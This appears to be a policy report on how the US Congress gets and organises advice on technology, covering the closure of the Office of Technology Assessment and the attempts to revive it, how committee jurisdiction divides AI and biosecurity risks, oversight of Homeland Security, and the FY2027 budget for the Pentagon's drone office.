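In the 1994 election, Republicans won the House for the first time in 40 years after promising to cut Congress's costs. Newt Gingrich, the new speaker, wanted to eliminate a whole agency to justify deeper cuts in the executive branch. OTA took less than 1% of the legislative branch's budget and was the easiest to remove. The bill that ended its funding became law in November 1995. Congress did not repeal the law that created OTA, so it could in principle reopen the office just by funding it.

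Graves and Schuman think OTA was closed far more for symbolic reasons than for anything it had done, and the testimony of one of its opponents supports them. David Mason of the Heritage Foundation told a House hearing in April 1995 that OTA did "good work and useful work" and could be a model for other agencies. He still wanted it closed, to give Republicans the moral authority to cut elsewhere. Some Democrats also thought it was expendable, including Senator Harry Reid, who called it "a luxury".

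Congress wanted to close an agency for symbolic reasons, but that does not explain why it chose OTA. GAO lost almost 900 staff between 1994 and 1996, about six times OTA's permanent workforce, and survived. Blair thinks OTA was chosen because it had served committee leaders and few ordinary members had ever used it. Many of those leaders lost their positions after the election, and the newcomers didn't know or care about OTA. Its best defenders were Republicans who had sat on its board, including Stevens, who had warned of its destruction 11 years earlier. Senator Charles Grassley argued that closing OTA would save nothing, because one of its studies, on computer purchases by the Social Security Administration, had saved $368 million. An attempt to move OTA's work into CRS, which is part of the Library of Congress, nearly succeeded, but the Librarian of Congress opposed it.

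OTA was slow. An 18-month study takes up most of a two-year Congress, and a study that arrives after the vote is not much use. Blair accepts that this hurt OTA, but says other sources of advice had the same problem, perhaps including the National Academies, where he later worked. Slowness probably did more to lose OTA supporters than to motivate anyone to close it.

The charge of duplication was weaker. OTA's studies sometimes covered the same ground as GAO's, and GAO had already raised problems with the Social Security computers. But Grassley told the Senate that GAO relied on OTA for the technical parts of its own work. He said 58% of OTA's staff had doctorates, compared with 4% of GAO's. Gingrich argued instead that members could simply ask scientists directly. Blair answers that members already got plenty of advice but needed someone independent to check it, as a house buyer needs an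 inspector.

The accounts disagree most about bias. Gingrich described OTA as a bureaucracy made up largely of liberal Democrats, and many Republicans still resented its reports on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Granger Morgan, an engineer who had worked at OTA, wrote in 1995 that it had got lost in a stampede to downsize. In *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025), he said its highly visible work on SDI was part of the trouble. Blair, who was there at the time, denies that the SDI reports were partisan and does not think they were the main reason for the closure. In a 1993 review, OTA's own staff did identify a possible bias in its policy options, which they said may have favoured federal action over market solutions.

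OTA's budget grew from about $15 million a year around the time of the Carter paper to a peak of $22 million a decade later, so Congress did not quickly punish it for the dispute. But Democrats controlled the House throughout that decade, and OTA's critics could not have closed it even if they had wanted to. The most likely explanation for its closure is that Gingrich needed something to cut, resentment made OTA an attractive choice, and hardly anyone outside the committees fought for it, in which case better studies would not have saved it.

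### GAO's team and the attempts at revival

Supporters soon tried to rebuild OTA and reached a compromise that gave the work to GAO. In 2001 Congress provided $500,000 for a trial. The first study, on using biometrics at the border, came out in November 2002, and outside evaluators said GAO "did a very good job". They also warned that GAO's culture as an audit organisation was quite different from the one technology assessment needs. An auditor compares a programme with its rules and targets, but a new technology may not have any yet.

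In 2004 Representatives Rush Holt, a Democrat and physicist, and Amo Houghton, a Republican, proposed a dedicated assessment centre inside GAO with a bipartisan board like OTA's. The bill failed, perhaps because of its cost. GAO kept producing a few assessments a year, and Congress made the work permanent in fiscal 2008. Holt also tried and failed to restart OTA itself. For fiscal 2011 he asked for $2.5 million to reopen it, and its budget was expected to grow to about $35 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Push for the Office of Technology Assessment* (2010).

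Both approaches advanced in 2019. In January, after encouragement from Senate appropriators, GAO launched its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team, which had grown to 157 people by 2023. In May the House appropriations committee approved a fiscal 2020 spending bill with $6 million for OTA, and in July a House committee on modernising Congress unanimously recommended reviving an updated version of the office. The Senate preferred GAO's team and wanted to wait for a study that Congress had commissioned from the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that advises on how to run government. The final spending law did not include the $6 million.

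The Academy reported that autumn and advised Congress to build on GAO's team instead of reviving OTA. It wanted CRS to do more quick work on science. It also proposed an Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor, which would help committees recruit specialists and watch for new developments, and a council to coordinate all these bodies. The advisor's office was the most original part of the plan because it addressed Congress's ability to use advice as well as the supply of it. Graves and Schuman objected that the Academy had assumed GAO should do the assessments and had not said how to divide the money. They had campaigned for OTA's return, but the objection is reasonable. The Academy also reported that several people it consulted feared audits would crowd out assessments, because GAO's team worked on both.

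GAO now says it can meet almost any congressional need in science and technology, but it still produces far fewer assessments than OTA did. GAO lists 44 assessments since 2019, some of them unfinished, or about six a year, while OTA completed 15 to 20 a year in the mid-1980s. In early 2020, GAO's science and technology team spent a little less than half of its resources on assessments. If that share still held in 2023, the equivalent of about 70 people worked on them, half of OTA's permanent staff. GAO also produces shorter work, such as a two-page explainer on AI agents in September 2025.

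Political support for OTA has shrunk. A 2019 bill by Representative Mark Takano to rename and update it had 50 Democratic co-sponsors and one Republican. The next two versions had 31 and 11 co-sponsors, all Democrats. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for $6 million for fiscal 2026, and Takano's office told Duffany that it planned to reintroduce the bill. Thom Tillis, the Republican who had sponsored the Senate version, decided not to sponsor it again. In September 2026, Moran argued in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (2026) that AI made rebuilding OTA necessary and that without it lawmakers had few sources of information other than the industry.

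Democrats also left OTA unfunded when they controlled both chambers in 2021 and 2022. Members who want better advice have reason to think GAO's team already provides it. The legislative branch also receives a tiny share of the money Congress distributes each year, 0.38% in fiscal 2019, and a new office would have to compete for it with members' own staff and the Capitol Police. As was true when OTA was struggling to survive, many members would gain a little from it, but few would gain enough to give up something else.

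### Three designs

The 2020 Physics Today commentary *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* supports restoring OTA but raises the question of where to put it. Congress could enlarge GAO's team, reopen OTA or do both. Graves and Schuman favour doing both. Under their proposal, GAO would assess federal programmes and spending, while a small new Technology Assessment Service would study emerging technologies and the regulation of private companies.

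GAO would be faster at first because it already has staff, contracts and two-page products, while a new office would have to recruit people and build a network of experts before it could publish much. After that, each office's speed would depend on the kind of studies Congress ordered. An 18-month study of frontier AI from either office would describe models that developers had already replaced. Takano's bill would have made OTA produce more short studies and answer requests from ordinary members, which would also have widened its support. Blair wants a mix of long and short work, which seems right because the quality of short answers depends on the longer research behind them.

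Reopening OTA would not by itself bring more foresight. The 1972 law required it to provide "early indications" of a technology's effects, but committee chairs mostly asked about current issues. In the late 1970s Peterson consulted more than 5,000 outsiders and listed long-term subjects to study, from water supply to disease prevention. The plan failed because the chairs on the board saw it as a threat to their own requests. A new OTA with the same rules would probably also focus on current issues. Graves and Schuman would let the director choose a share of the studies, including some that look 20 years ahead or more. GAO has set up a centre for foresight and in November 2024 published the first of a planned annual series on emerging technologies. These efforts could identify a danger early, but a committee would still have to be willing to hear about it.

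It is harder to judge whether a revived OTA or GAO would be more independent, because they have different weaknesses. OTA's board gave members of both parties a reason to defend its work, but a divided board could also hold back a report it disliked. The majority's leaders chose the minority's members too, so they could pick people who would cause no trouble. Graves and Schuman would give the minority's leaders a say in these appointments and make the board more advisory, though they admit that members with less power might care less about the office. GAO has no such board, and its head normally serves for 15 years, which makes pressure from members easier to resist, but the president chooses the head from names that congressional leaders recommend. GAO has had only an acting head since the last term ended, and Schuman told Duffany that most members would be asking whether it could stay independent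 of the White House. GAO's auditors are also used to establishing facts, and critics doubt that GAO is flexible enough to explain the competing values in questions such as whether parents should be able to edit their children's genes.

Having two offices creates a new problem for a subject like an AI model that could help someone design a pathogen. The new service would cover the developer's safeguards, while GAO would cover federal research funding and public health laboratories. Graves and Schuman expect some subjects to overlap and would leave the directors to settle each case with whoever requested the study. That might work, but it would divide Congress's advice the way its committees are already divided. A single office could still miss the connections, but one person would be responsible for finding them.

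GAO is more likely to survive politically than a separate office. A small office is easy to abolish, as OTA's closure in 1995 showed, and critics would again object that two offices duplicate each other's work. GAO is useful to too many members to be abolished, but fights over its budget can still affect its scientists. In June 2025 Gene Dodaro, then its head, warned that the proposed House cut would force GAO to curtail its science and technology work. Democrats will run the House appropriations committee again from January 2027, which makes a request for OTA funding more likely to succeed. But the committee approved the money under Democrats in 2019, and the Senate rejected it.

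Congress could get some of the benefits of an independent office without creating one. Graves and Schuman suggest giving GAO's team its own budget line and hiring power, and perhaps a bipartisan board adapted from the Holt and Houghton plan. A separate budget line would make it harder to divert the team's money to audits, but it would also make the team an easier target for cuts. The board would give a few members of each party a personal stake in the work. The only Republicans who fought hard for OTA in 1995 had such a stake, though they could not save it.

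## Why does no single committee cover many threats?

Congress divides its work among committees by subject. House Rule X and Senate Rule XXV list what each standing committee handles.

Rule X of the U.S. *Rules of the House of Representatives* lists what each committee covers. Most entries name a field of policy, such as public health, or an industry, such as insurance. Some name an agency, such as NASA, which is assigned to the science committee. Very few name a threat, such as terrorism or insect pests. Much of the list dates from 1946, when Congress merged more than 40 House committees into 19. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Jurisdiction and Referral* (2014) describes Rule X as largely the product of a time when government did less and its policies overlapped less.

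### How bills reach committees

Members who introduce a bill don't choose its committee. In the House, the Speaker formally refers each bill, but in practice the parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, makes the decision. Since 1975, the House has been able to send a bill to several committees at once. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the House* explains that the committee that handles the bill's main subject becomes the primary committee. The others receive the whole bill, but each should change only the parts within its own jurisdiction. Once the primary committee has finished, the Speaker usually gives the others a deadline. The primary committee rarely has one, so it can delay the bill by not acting on it.

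The Senate normally sends a bill to a single committee, the one whose subject "predominates". Oleszek (2021) explains in *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the Senate* that this is usually the subject that takes up the most text. But a bill that raises revenue goes to the Finance Committee even if the tax is a small part of it. Two committees can share a bill if every senator consents. A 1977 rule also lets the party leaders jointly propose this, but apparently they had never done so by 2021. Oleszek illustrates the difficulty with forest fires. One Senate committee handles most federal forests and another handles state, tribal and private ones, but a fire can burn across both.

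### How committees win new subjects

The rules on committee jurisdiction rarely mention a new technology, so somebody has to decide which committee handles it. King (1994), in *The Nature of Congressional Committee Jurisdictions*, showed that this is decided mostly through bill referrals. When a bill falls between two committees, the parliamentarian refers it to the one that already handles the closest subject, and that choice becomes a precedent for later bills. Even a mistaken referral sets a precedent if nobody corrects it. Congress sometimes rewrites the rules years later, but King found that these reforms mostly confirmed changes that had already happened.

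King tested this on the House commerce committee using its published hearings from 1947 to 1990. Just after the 1946 reform, more than 90% of its hearing activity on bills concerned subjects the rules assigned to it. By 1974, more than a third concerned other subjects. The committee gained 133 new subjects over the whole period, 110 of them in connection with bills it already had a claim to. For instance, it got car safety because it already handled interstate transport.

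The committee acquired public health through its original responsibility for shipping, which led to quarantine rules at ports and, in 1798, to a federal Marine Hospital Service. After repeated steamboat boiler explosions, the service put hospitals along the busiest rivers. When yellow fever and cholera spread later in the 19th century, it was the only federal health organisation able to help. By 1900 the committee had broad control of health bills, although this wasn't in the written rules until 1946. Its successor, Energy and Commerce, would still handle much of the legislation on an engineered pathogen.

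Members have good reasons to compete for subjects. One committee's staff director told King that anyone without a seat at the table was "a nobody". James Florio, who chaired a House subcommittee in the 1980s, said that jurisdiction gave him a forum where he could influence public opinion and so gain clout. Some committees employed "border cops", staff who guarded their subjects and looked for new ones. In *Turf Wars*, the book that followed the article, King traces changes in jurisdiction partly to legislators seeking an electoral advantage. Members who write an industry's rules can also hope for donations from it.

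For the same reasons, committees rarely give up a subject. The Congressional Research Service's *Resolving House Committee Jurisdictional Disputes* quotes a House chairman: "Nobody in this institution gives up jurisdiction they believe is rightfully theirs."

### An AI model and a pathogen

These boundaries divide a single threat among several committees, as in the earlier example of an AI model that could help someone design a pathogen. The table lists the main committees involved. It draws on the House rules, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Rules of the Committee on Energy and Commerce* (2025), and the U.S. Senate's *Standing Rules of the Senate*.

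| Subject | House committee | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|
| Public health and biomedical research | Energy and Commerce | Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions |
| Rules for AI developers and DNA sellers | Energy and Commerce | Commerce, Science, and Transportation |
| Technical standards and general civilian research | Science, Space, and Technology | Commerce, Science, and Transportation |
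| Homeland security | Homeland Security | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |
| Military biodefence | Armed Services | Armed Services |
| Intelligence | Intelligence | Intelligence |
| Export controls | Foreign Affairs | Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs |
| Animal diseases | Agriculture | Agriculture, Nutrition, and Forestry |
| Annual funding | Appropriations | Appropriations |

That makes eight committees in each chamber. The second row involves some judgement, because neither chamber's list includes AI developers or companies that sell synthetic DNA. Both lists include interstate commerce, the most likely basis for regulating them. The Senate's printed rule also omits homeland security, because a 2004 resolution changed the homeland security committee's duties without amending the rule. The appropriations committees also divide the subject, with separate subcommittees funding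 health, commerce, defence and homeland security.

The two chambers also divide subjects among their committees differently. In the House, one committee could deal with the AI developer, the DNA seller and the public health laboratory, while the Senate splits them between two. The House moved export controls from its banking committee to its foreign affairs committee in 1975, but the Senate's banking committee still has them.

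Suppose a member introduces a bill to reduce the risk. It requires developers to test whether their models give dangerous biological help, and DNA sellers to screen their orders. It tells the government's standards institute to design the tests and restricts exports of the riskiest models. In the House, Energy and Commerce would probably be the primary committee, with Science and Foreign Affairs as additional committees. If Foreign Affairs weakened the export controls, it could not compensate by tightening the DNA screening, because Energy and Commerce would have jurisdiction over that part of the bill.

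In the Senate, the whole bill would probably go to the commerce committee. If more of its text were about public health than about companies, it might go to the health committee instead. The banking committee handles export controls, but it would not formally receive the bill unless the Senate agreed to a second referral.

Several committees could examine whether all the safeguards together make the risk tolerable and, if they don't, which one to strengthen first, but none has to. House Homeland Security has jurisdiction over "overall homeland security policy" and can review any related government activity. But a private developer's tests are not a government activity, and the committee does not control the rules for DNA sellers or the funding of public health laboratories. Under House rules, committee chairs must also coordinate their plans for reviewing programmes and agencies, and the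 Speaker, with the House's approval, can appoint a temporary committee to review a matter that crosses boundaries. Someone has to decide to use these powers, though, and a temporary oversight committee would still leave the laws to the permanent ones.

Warnings can also get lost between committees. The House intelligence committee must include members from Appropriations, Armed Services, Foreign Affairs and Judiciary, so each of those committees has someone who sees the intelligence committee's classified material. The rules don't require a member from Energy and Commerce, which writes public health law. The intelligence committee must promptly alert other committees to matters that need their attention, but it first has to recognise when a report, such as one about a foreign laboratory, also matters to Energy and Commerce.

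### Homeland security after 2001

Congress has faced strong public pressure to fix this kind of division at least once. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it merged 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission urged Congress to create "a single, principal point of oversight and review" for homeland security, with no more than one authorising committee and one appropriations subcommittee in each chamber.

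The House and Senate appropriations committees had already each set up a subcommittee for the Department of Homeland Security. That was probably the easier change, because it only rearranged work within existing committees. On the authorising side, the House made its new homeland security committee permanent in 2005, and the Senate gave oversight of the department to its governmental affairs committee. But Roll Call's *Oversight Confusion Hinders Security Policy* (2011) reported that Congress did not limit the other committees that claimed jurisdiction over the department.

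The Heritage Foundation's *Stopping the Chaos* explains that when Congress created the Department of Homeland Security, congressional leaders left oversight of various parts with the committees that already handled them, because taking those parts away would have caused "tremendous political anguish". The House rules still reflect these compromises. The House Homeland Security Committee handles customs, "except customs revenue", and border security, except immigration policy. The rules did not give it the department's cybersecurity functions until 2023.

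In 2004 the Department of Homeland Security answered to 88 committees and subcommittees (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2014). About ten years later it answered to 92, plus 27 caucuses, commissions and other groups. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, still put the figure at more than 90 in 2020. Lawfare, a national security site, has put it at 100, so the exact number probably depends on what people include. Congress has about 210 standing committees and subcommittees today, so roughly two in five had some jurisdiction over this one department. By comparison, 36 oversaw the much larger Defense Department (Tucker and Inserra, 2014, *Excessive Oversight Harms U.S. Homeland Security*). Many of the committees counted probably had only a marginal role, so the totals exaggerate how many were watching Homeland Security closely.

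In a 2014 statement to the House Rules Committee, a member said the department had taken part in 289 hearings and 4,300 briefings and other meetings in one two-year Congress. The committees almost never coordinated these sessions, so officials repeated themselves and received conflicting guidance. In a 2010 letter reported in the Associated Press's *INSIDE WASHINGTON*, Janet Napolitano, then the department's secretary, complained that staff often spent more time answering Congress than doing their main jobs.

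That can't have been true of the department as a whole. In 2009 the department spent the equivalent of 66 work-years answering congressional inquiries, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, and it had more than 200,000 employees, so this was a tiny share of its time. Napolitano's complaint may have been fair for a small number of senior officials, whose time is harder to replace.

Divided oversight may have done more harm by making it difficult to set priorities. Bob Graham, a former Democratic senator, thought the country was "distinctly less secure from a biological or chemical attack" than it would have been with a more targeted effort to identify the worst threats. His opinion is informed, but nobody can measure the difference. More overseers may not give Congress more control. Good Authority's *There's just one Department of Homeland Security* cites research on this and questions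 whether spreading oversight so widely is an effective way to influence an agency. When two committees give an agency opposite instructions, the agency can often follow the one it prefers.

Ten years after their report, the former commissioners called congressional reform their most important unfulfilled recommendation. Congress knew about the problem, since it had a specific proposal from a respected commission and had heard the same complaint from secretaries of the department. Responsibility seems to have stayed divided because the committees that would have had to give up power had little reason to do so.

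### How Congress has handled AI

Congress also had no committee dedicated to AI when it emerged, and many committees claimed a part of it. Eight committees and subcommittees had already held hearings on it in 2023. In May 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, published a guide for congressional staff that lists 15 committees with a role in AI policy. The full number is higher because the guide leaves out the appropriations committees and the Senate health committee.

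Several of the bills in the guide rely on powers their committees already had. House Foreign Affairs advanced a bill that would let the president require export licences for AI systems that could, for example, enable weapons of mass destruction. House Science advanced one to give a government AI safety body a firm basis in law. Both might help with the pathogen problem, but export licences wouldn't cover users inside the United States, and a testing body can't make developers fix what it finds unless the law gives it that power. The guide also credits the Senate homeland security committee with a broader bill that would require developers to evaluate and guard against biological and other threats.

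Congressional leaders tried to address AI as a whole through two temporary groups. In the Senate, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, another Democrat and two Republicans held nine private forums in late 2023 with company executives, researchers and advocates. In May 2024 the group published a roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. The group recommended that federal spending on non-defence AI innovation reach at least $32 billion a year, and it left the existing committees to write the laws.

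The House task force, which party leaders announced in February 2024, had 12 members from each party. Its report that December contained 66 findings and 89 recommendations on subjects from national security to farming. Neither the task force nor the Senate group could send a bill to its full chamber. They could only recommend what the committees should do.

Both groups let members from different committees hear the same evidence, which is one way to build expertise that spans committees. Some of that expertise has lasted. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the House task force, now chairs the science committee's research and technology subcommittee and also sits on Energy and Commerce. Two of the most relevant House committees therefore share a well-informed member, but they would lose that connection if he changed committees or left Congress. Members who want something more permanent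 have proposed a select or joint committee on AI.

### The case for division

Putting everything in one committee would have drawbacks too. Several committees hear from different agencies and experts, so one may notice what another has missed. A health committee might not think about the theft of an AI model, while an intelligence committee may know little about how hospitals detect an outbreak. Dividing the work also gives members more than one place to seek a hearing. If the chair of a single AI committee thought the pathogen risk was fanciful, the committee might not examine it for years.

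Existing committees also have experience that a new one would need time to build. The Congressional Research Service reports that, in the debate over a permanent House homeland security committee, some people cited Congress's record as strong evidence that the existing committees could act.

A single committee may also be easier for an industry to capture, because lobbyists need to win over fewer people. Congress has put a dangerous technology under one committee before. From 1946, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy handled nuclear legislation for both chambers, and its members came to know the subject well. But critics eventually saw it as a promoter of the nuclear industry it was supposed to oversee. When Congress abolished it in 1977, the House divided its work among several committees, including Armed Services, Foreign Affairs and Science.

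But rival sources of information are useful only if someone compares them. Around 90 committees and subcommittees questioned the Department of Homeland Security, and they rarely coordinated. The risk of capture is a good reason to let several committees investigate AI and write bills about it, but a much weaker reason to let them all ignore how their parts of the pathogen problem fit together. A legislature could make one committee responsible for examining the whole problem while the others kept their powers.

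## How are budgets for future weapons set?

The Pentagon proposes what to spend on new weapons, and Congress responds with two bills. The House and Senate armed services committees write the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which authorises the spending, and the defence subcommittees of the two appropriations committees write the bill that provides the money. Responsibility is clearer here than for AI or pathogens, because all four panels look at the same budget every year. But they often have to judge a weapon before anyone has built it.

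The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) is a Pentagon office that develops drones and the software to control them. Its budget shows how the process works and how an administration can get around much of it. The office received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. The requested increase is apparently the largest in one year for any defence programme or office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

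Only $1 billion of the request was in the base budget, which goes through the annual bills. The other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a fast-track procedure that lets a majority party pass some budget bills without the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate.

### Inside the Pentagon

The Pentagon's annual budget cycle dates from the early 1960s and has four steps: planning, programming, budgeting and execution, which is the spending itself. In planning, the defence secretary's office decides which threats matter most and what the forces should be able to do about them. This is the main chance to ask whether the military wants a certain kind of weapon at all. In programming, the armed services propose what to develop and buy over the next five years. The secretary's analysts, in the office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, check the costs and suggest alternatives. In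 budgeting, the Pentagon's comptroller and the White House budget office review prices and timing for the coming year.

Other officials can ask whether a weapon is feasible or safe. An under secretary oversees research and engineering, and a separate office reviews how major weapons perform in realistic tests. The Pentagon also consults outside scientists, including JASON, a group of mostly academics.

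Congress is adjusting some of these checks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on the leadership of the testing office, the advisory role of JASON, a permanent legal basis for the Pentagon's science board, and the review of research budgets. An earlier draft from the House Armed Services Committee titled the budget section "Budget Review and Certification", but the December heading uses "guidance" instead, which suggests a weaker power.

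All these officials work for the department requesting the money. They may disagree sharply about a weapon, but Congress normally receives only the final request. Members created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) partly because they did not want to rely on advice from departments seeking funding.

Work on a budget also starts early, usually about two years before the money becomes available, so planning for fiscal 2027 would normally have begun around the start of 2025. DAWG's director, Lieutenant General Steven Marks, said in September 2026 that the group had existed for just over a year. The Pentagon had therefore probably done much of its 2027 planning before DAWG existed.

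### The stages of research money

The Pentagon sorts its research budget by how close the work is to a usable weapon. The examples below use a hypothetical swarm of small drones.

| Stage | What the money pays for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | Scientific knowledge with no product in mind | The mathematics of how many simple machines coordinate |
| Applied research | Work on a military problem | A simulated swarm that divides up a search area |
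| Advanced technology development | Early trials of the technology | Twenty modified commercial drones at a test range |
| Prototypes | Versions close to the final design | A purpose-built drone that flies in wind and under radio jamming |
| System development | Engineering for production, and formal tests | The design that a factory will make |
| Operational system development | Upgrades to weapons already in use | New software for drones that units already have |

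Two further categories pay for support, such as test ranges, and for some software programmes.

The right question for a committee to ask depends on the stage. Demanding a production cost for basic research makes little sense, but a committee can reasonably ask whether the idea contradicts anything scientists already know. By the prototype stage, it can ask for test results. During system development, the Pentagon should be able to say who will operate the weapon, what it will cost to keep and what happens when it fails. Cancelling also gets harder, for the reason Collingridge gave: by the later stages, a weapon has a contractor, a workforce and members of Congress who represent the factory's district.

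DAWG's request didn't fit this scheme well. The Pentagon asked for all $54.6 billion as research and development money, but a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that the $53.6 billion would also cover procurement, operations, training and maintenance. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who directs force structure and resources for the Joint Staff, told reporters that the Pentagon can buy items with research money but typically doesn't buy large quantities of any one item with it. He expected DAWG to keep changing what it bought.

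That is a sensible way to buy drones, which go out of date quickly, but it meant that a committee couldn't tell from the budget category whether it was paying for an experiment or for thousands of finished weapons. The sum was also far larger than experiments usually get. The Senate appropriators' bill for 2027 would give the Army and Navy a combined $49.3 billion for all their research and development, less than the Pentagon wanted for DAWG alone.

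### Program elements

Within each stage, the Pentagon divides research money into program elements, which are numbered lines in the budget. In the number 0601102A, for example, "06" means research and development, "01" means basic research and "A" means the Army.

Each program element has its own justification document, which covers the purpose of the work, funding for the past, current and coming years, past achievements and planned work. For later stages, it also covers contracts and the test schedule. A staff member can compare this year's schedule with last year's, notice that a test has slipped by 18 months and ask why the Pentagon still wants production money on the original date.

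The programme's own supporters write these documents, and they describe plans more fully than doubts. A budget line can also be too broad to reveal much. Still, the documents give a generalist a starting point, and they put the Pentagon on record with statements that a committee can check a year later.

Congress can only use the documents if they arrive in time. By law, the president should send Congress a budget by the first Monday in February. In 2026, Congress received an outline on April 3 and amounts for individual programmes on April 21 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 Defense Budget*, 2026). DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon would release more budget material over the following days. The House Armed Services Committee approved its bill on June 4 (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026), just over six weeks after the April 21 release.

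### What the committees can do

The 2027 defence request of $1.45 trillion comes to about $26 billion for each of the 56 people who worked for the House Armed Services Committee in 2023, and many of them dealt with subjects other than weapons. The defence appropriations subcommittees have smaller staffs. The armed services committees and defence appropriations subcommittees in both chambers can ask GAO to investigate a programme, and GAO already reviews many of the largest ones every year. A staff member who has followed submarines for ten years may know them very well, but there may be nobody on the committee with that experience of a new kind of weapon.

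The committees can still change the plans for a weapon that exists only on paper. The Pentagon asked for $1.84 billion for a new battleship. The Senate Armed Services Committee cut this to $0.84 billion and called the advance procurement money "early to need", meaning that the Pentagon had asked for it too soon. The committee could see this from the budget line without having to decide whether battleships were a good idea or whether this one would work.

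Committees also use these budget lines to add weapons. The Pentagon's 2027 request included no money for a nuclear cruise missile launched from ships or submarines, but the House would authorise $180 million for it and the Senate committee $250 million. So detailed review doesn't necessarily make Congress more cautious, because members can use it to protect projects they favour as well as to stop bad ones.

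### How the committees handled DAWG

Marks appeared before the Senate Armed Services Committee on March 5, 2026, at a hearing on small drones. The transcript, *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026), lists twelve senators as present. The chairman, Roger Wicker, asked where the money for larger drones would come from. Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, asked how the armed services would take over the Pentagon's drone programmes, whether American suppliers could replace Chinese parts, and whether the Pentagon had delivered a report on which existing programmes drones could replace.

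These were good questions about supply and management, but neither senator asked in their opening statement whether the software that guides such weapons would behave reliably. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes another speaker, who warned that AI targeting was outpacing the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The hearing came almost seven weeks before the detailed request, so the senators could not yet examine the plan to spend $54.6 billion.

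In their bills, three of the four committees supported exactly the $1 billion in the base budget, and the fourth wanted to add to it.

| Committee | Stage reached | DAWG money in the bill |
|---|---|---|
| House Armed Services | Approved in June, passed by the House on July 22 | $1 billion |
| Senate Armed Services | Approved in June, 18–9 | $1 billion, with a limit until overdue reports arrive |
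| House Appropriations | Approved on June 24, 34–27 | $1 billion |
| Senate Appropriations | Draft published in November | An additional $3 billion, spread across the armed services |

The Senate Armed Services bill would have limited how much of DAWG's funds and the defence secretary's travel expenses the Pentagon could use until it delivered reports that earlier defence acts had required. Such a limit is one of the simplest tools a committee has, and it doesn't take technical expertise. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) interprets both chambers' bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy.

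The same committee wanted to let the Pentagon create a command, led by a four-star general, for robotic and autonomous weapons. Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat, supported the idea but pointed out that the command was optional, according to Defense One's *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (2026). The Pentagon would work out with the committee what the command might look like.

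The House defence appropriations subcommittee considered the FY27 defence appropriations bill at a closed meeting on June 11, the day after publishing it (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Releases FY27 Defense Appropriations Bill*, 2026). The full committee approved the bill two weeks later (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act*, 2026).

The Senate appropriators made the largest change. According to the summary in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, they put into the regular bill nearly $69 billion that the administration had wanted to pass through reconciliation, including the extra $3 billion for DAWG. They spread their drone money across the armed services so that adapting to drones would remain a priority for all of them. That should make the services more interested in whether the drones are useful, but it could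 also weaken DAWG's efforts to standardise them. Marks said that one Special Forces group was using six to eight systems in an exercise, each needing different skills, and that the military should pick one or two.

None of the annual bills required a decision on the other $53.6 billion. A committee could approve DAWG's base budget, which more than quadrupled its funding, without saying whether the much larger plan made sense.

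### Where the 2027 bills stand

On December 8, 2026, the House and Senate armed services committees each released a version of the final NDAA. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) said its text was based on its own June bill and the one the House passed in July. The House version authorises $1.15 trillion, the same as the base request, and leaves out the $350 billion the administration wanted through reconciliation, according to Smith's *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (2026). It runs to 4,110 pages, and the House Rules Committee planned to meet on it the next day, so few members outside the armed services committees could have read much of it by then.

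The House and Senate still disagreed about how to pass the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including temporary government funding, while the House kept them separate. Congress has passed an NDAA every year since 1961, so it will probably pass this one too.

The NDAA does not provide money, though, and Congress has not passed a defence appropriations bill for 2027. The current temporary funding expires on December 11, and the House's proposed extension would last until March 19. Temporary funding normally keeps programmes at the previous year's rate and prevents them from starting anything new. Unless Congress makes an exception, DAWG could spend nearly half the fiscal year at the $225.9 million rate, even though all four committees want to give it much more.

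Reconciliation looks even less likely to provide the rest. In the autumn, the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, called it an "open question" whether his party had the votes for the defence package, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question" whether Senate GOP can pass* (2026). In November Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen". Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) reported him saying that any bill that passed would have to be "skinnied down" to deal with the shortfall that operations in Venezuela and Iran had left in the defence budget. Democrats take over the House in January, so Republicans have only weeks left to pass a bill on their own.

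Marks told a conference in September that he did not know whether DAWG would get the full amount. He was more worried about getting nothing and losing momentum, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* (2026). If DAWG loses most of its $54.6 billion, it will probably be because Republican leaders could not find the votes, not because a committee examined the plan line by line and found it unworkable.

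### What reconciliation bypasses

In a reconciliation bill, the budget committees instruct the armed services committees to write the defence part. The appropriations committees, which normally decide how much each programme receives, have no formal role in that part. This spending therefore skips the second of Congress's two regular reviews.

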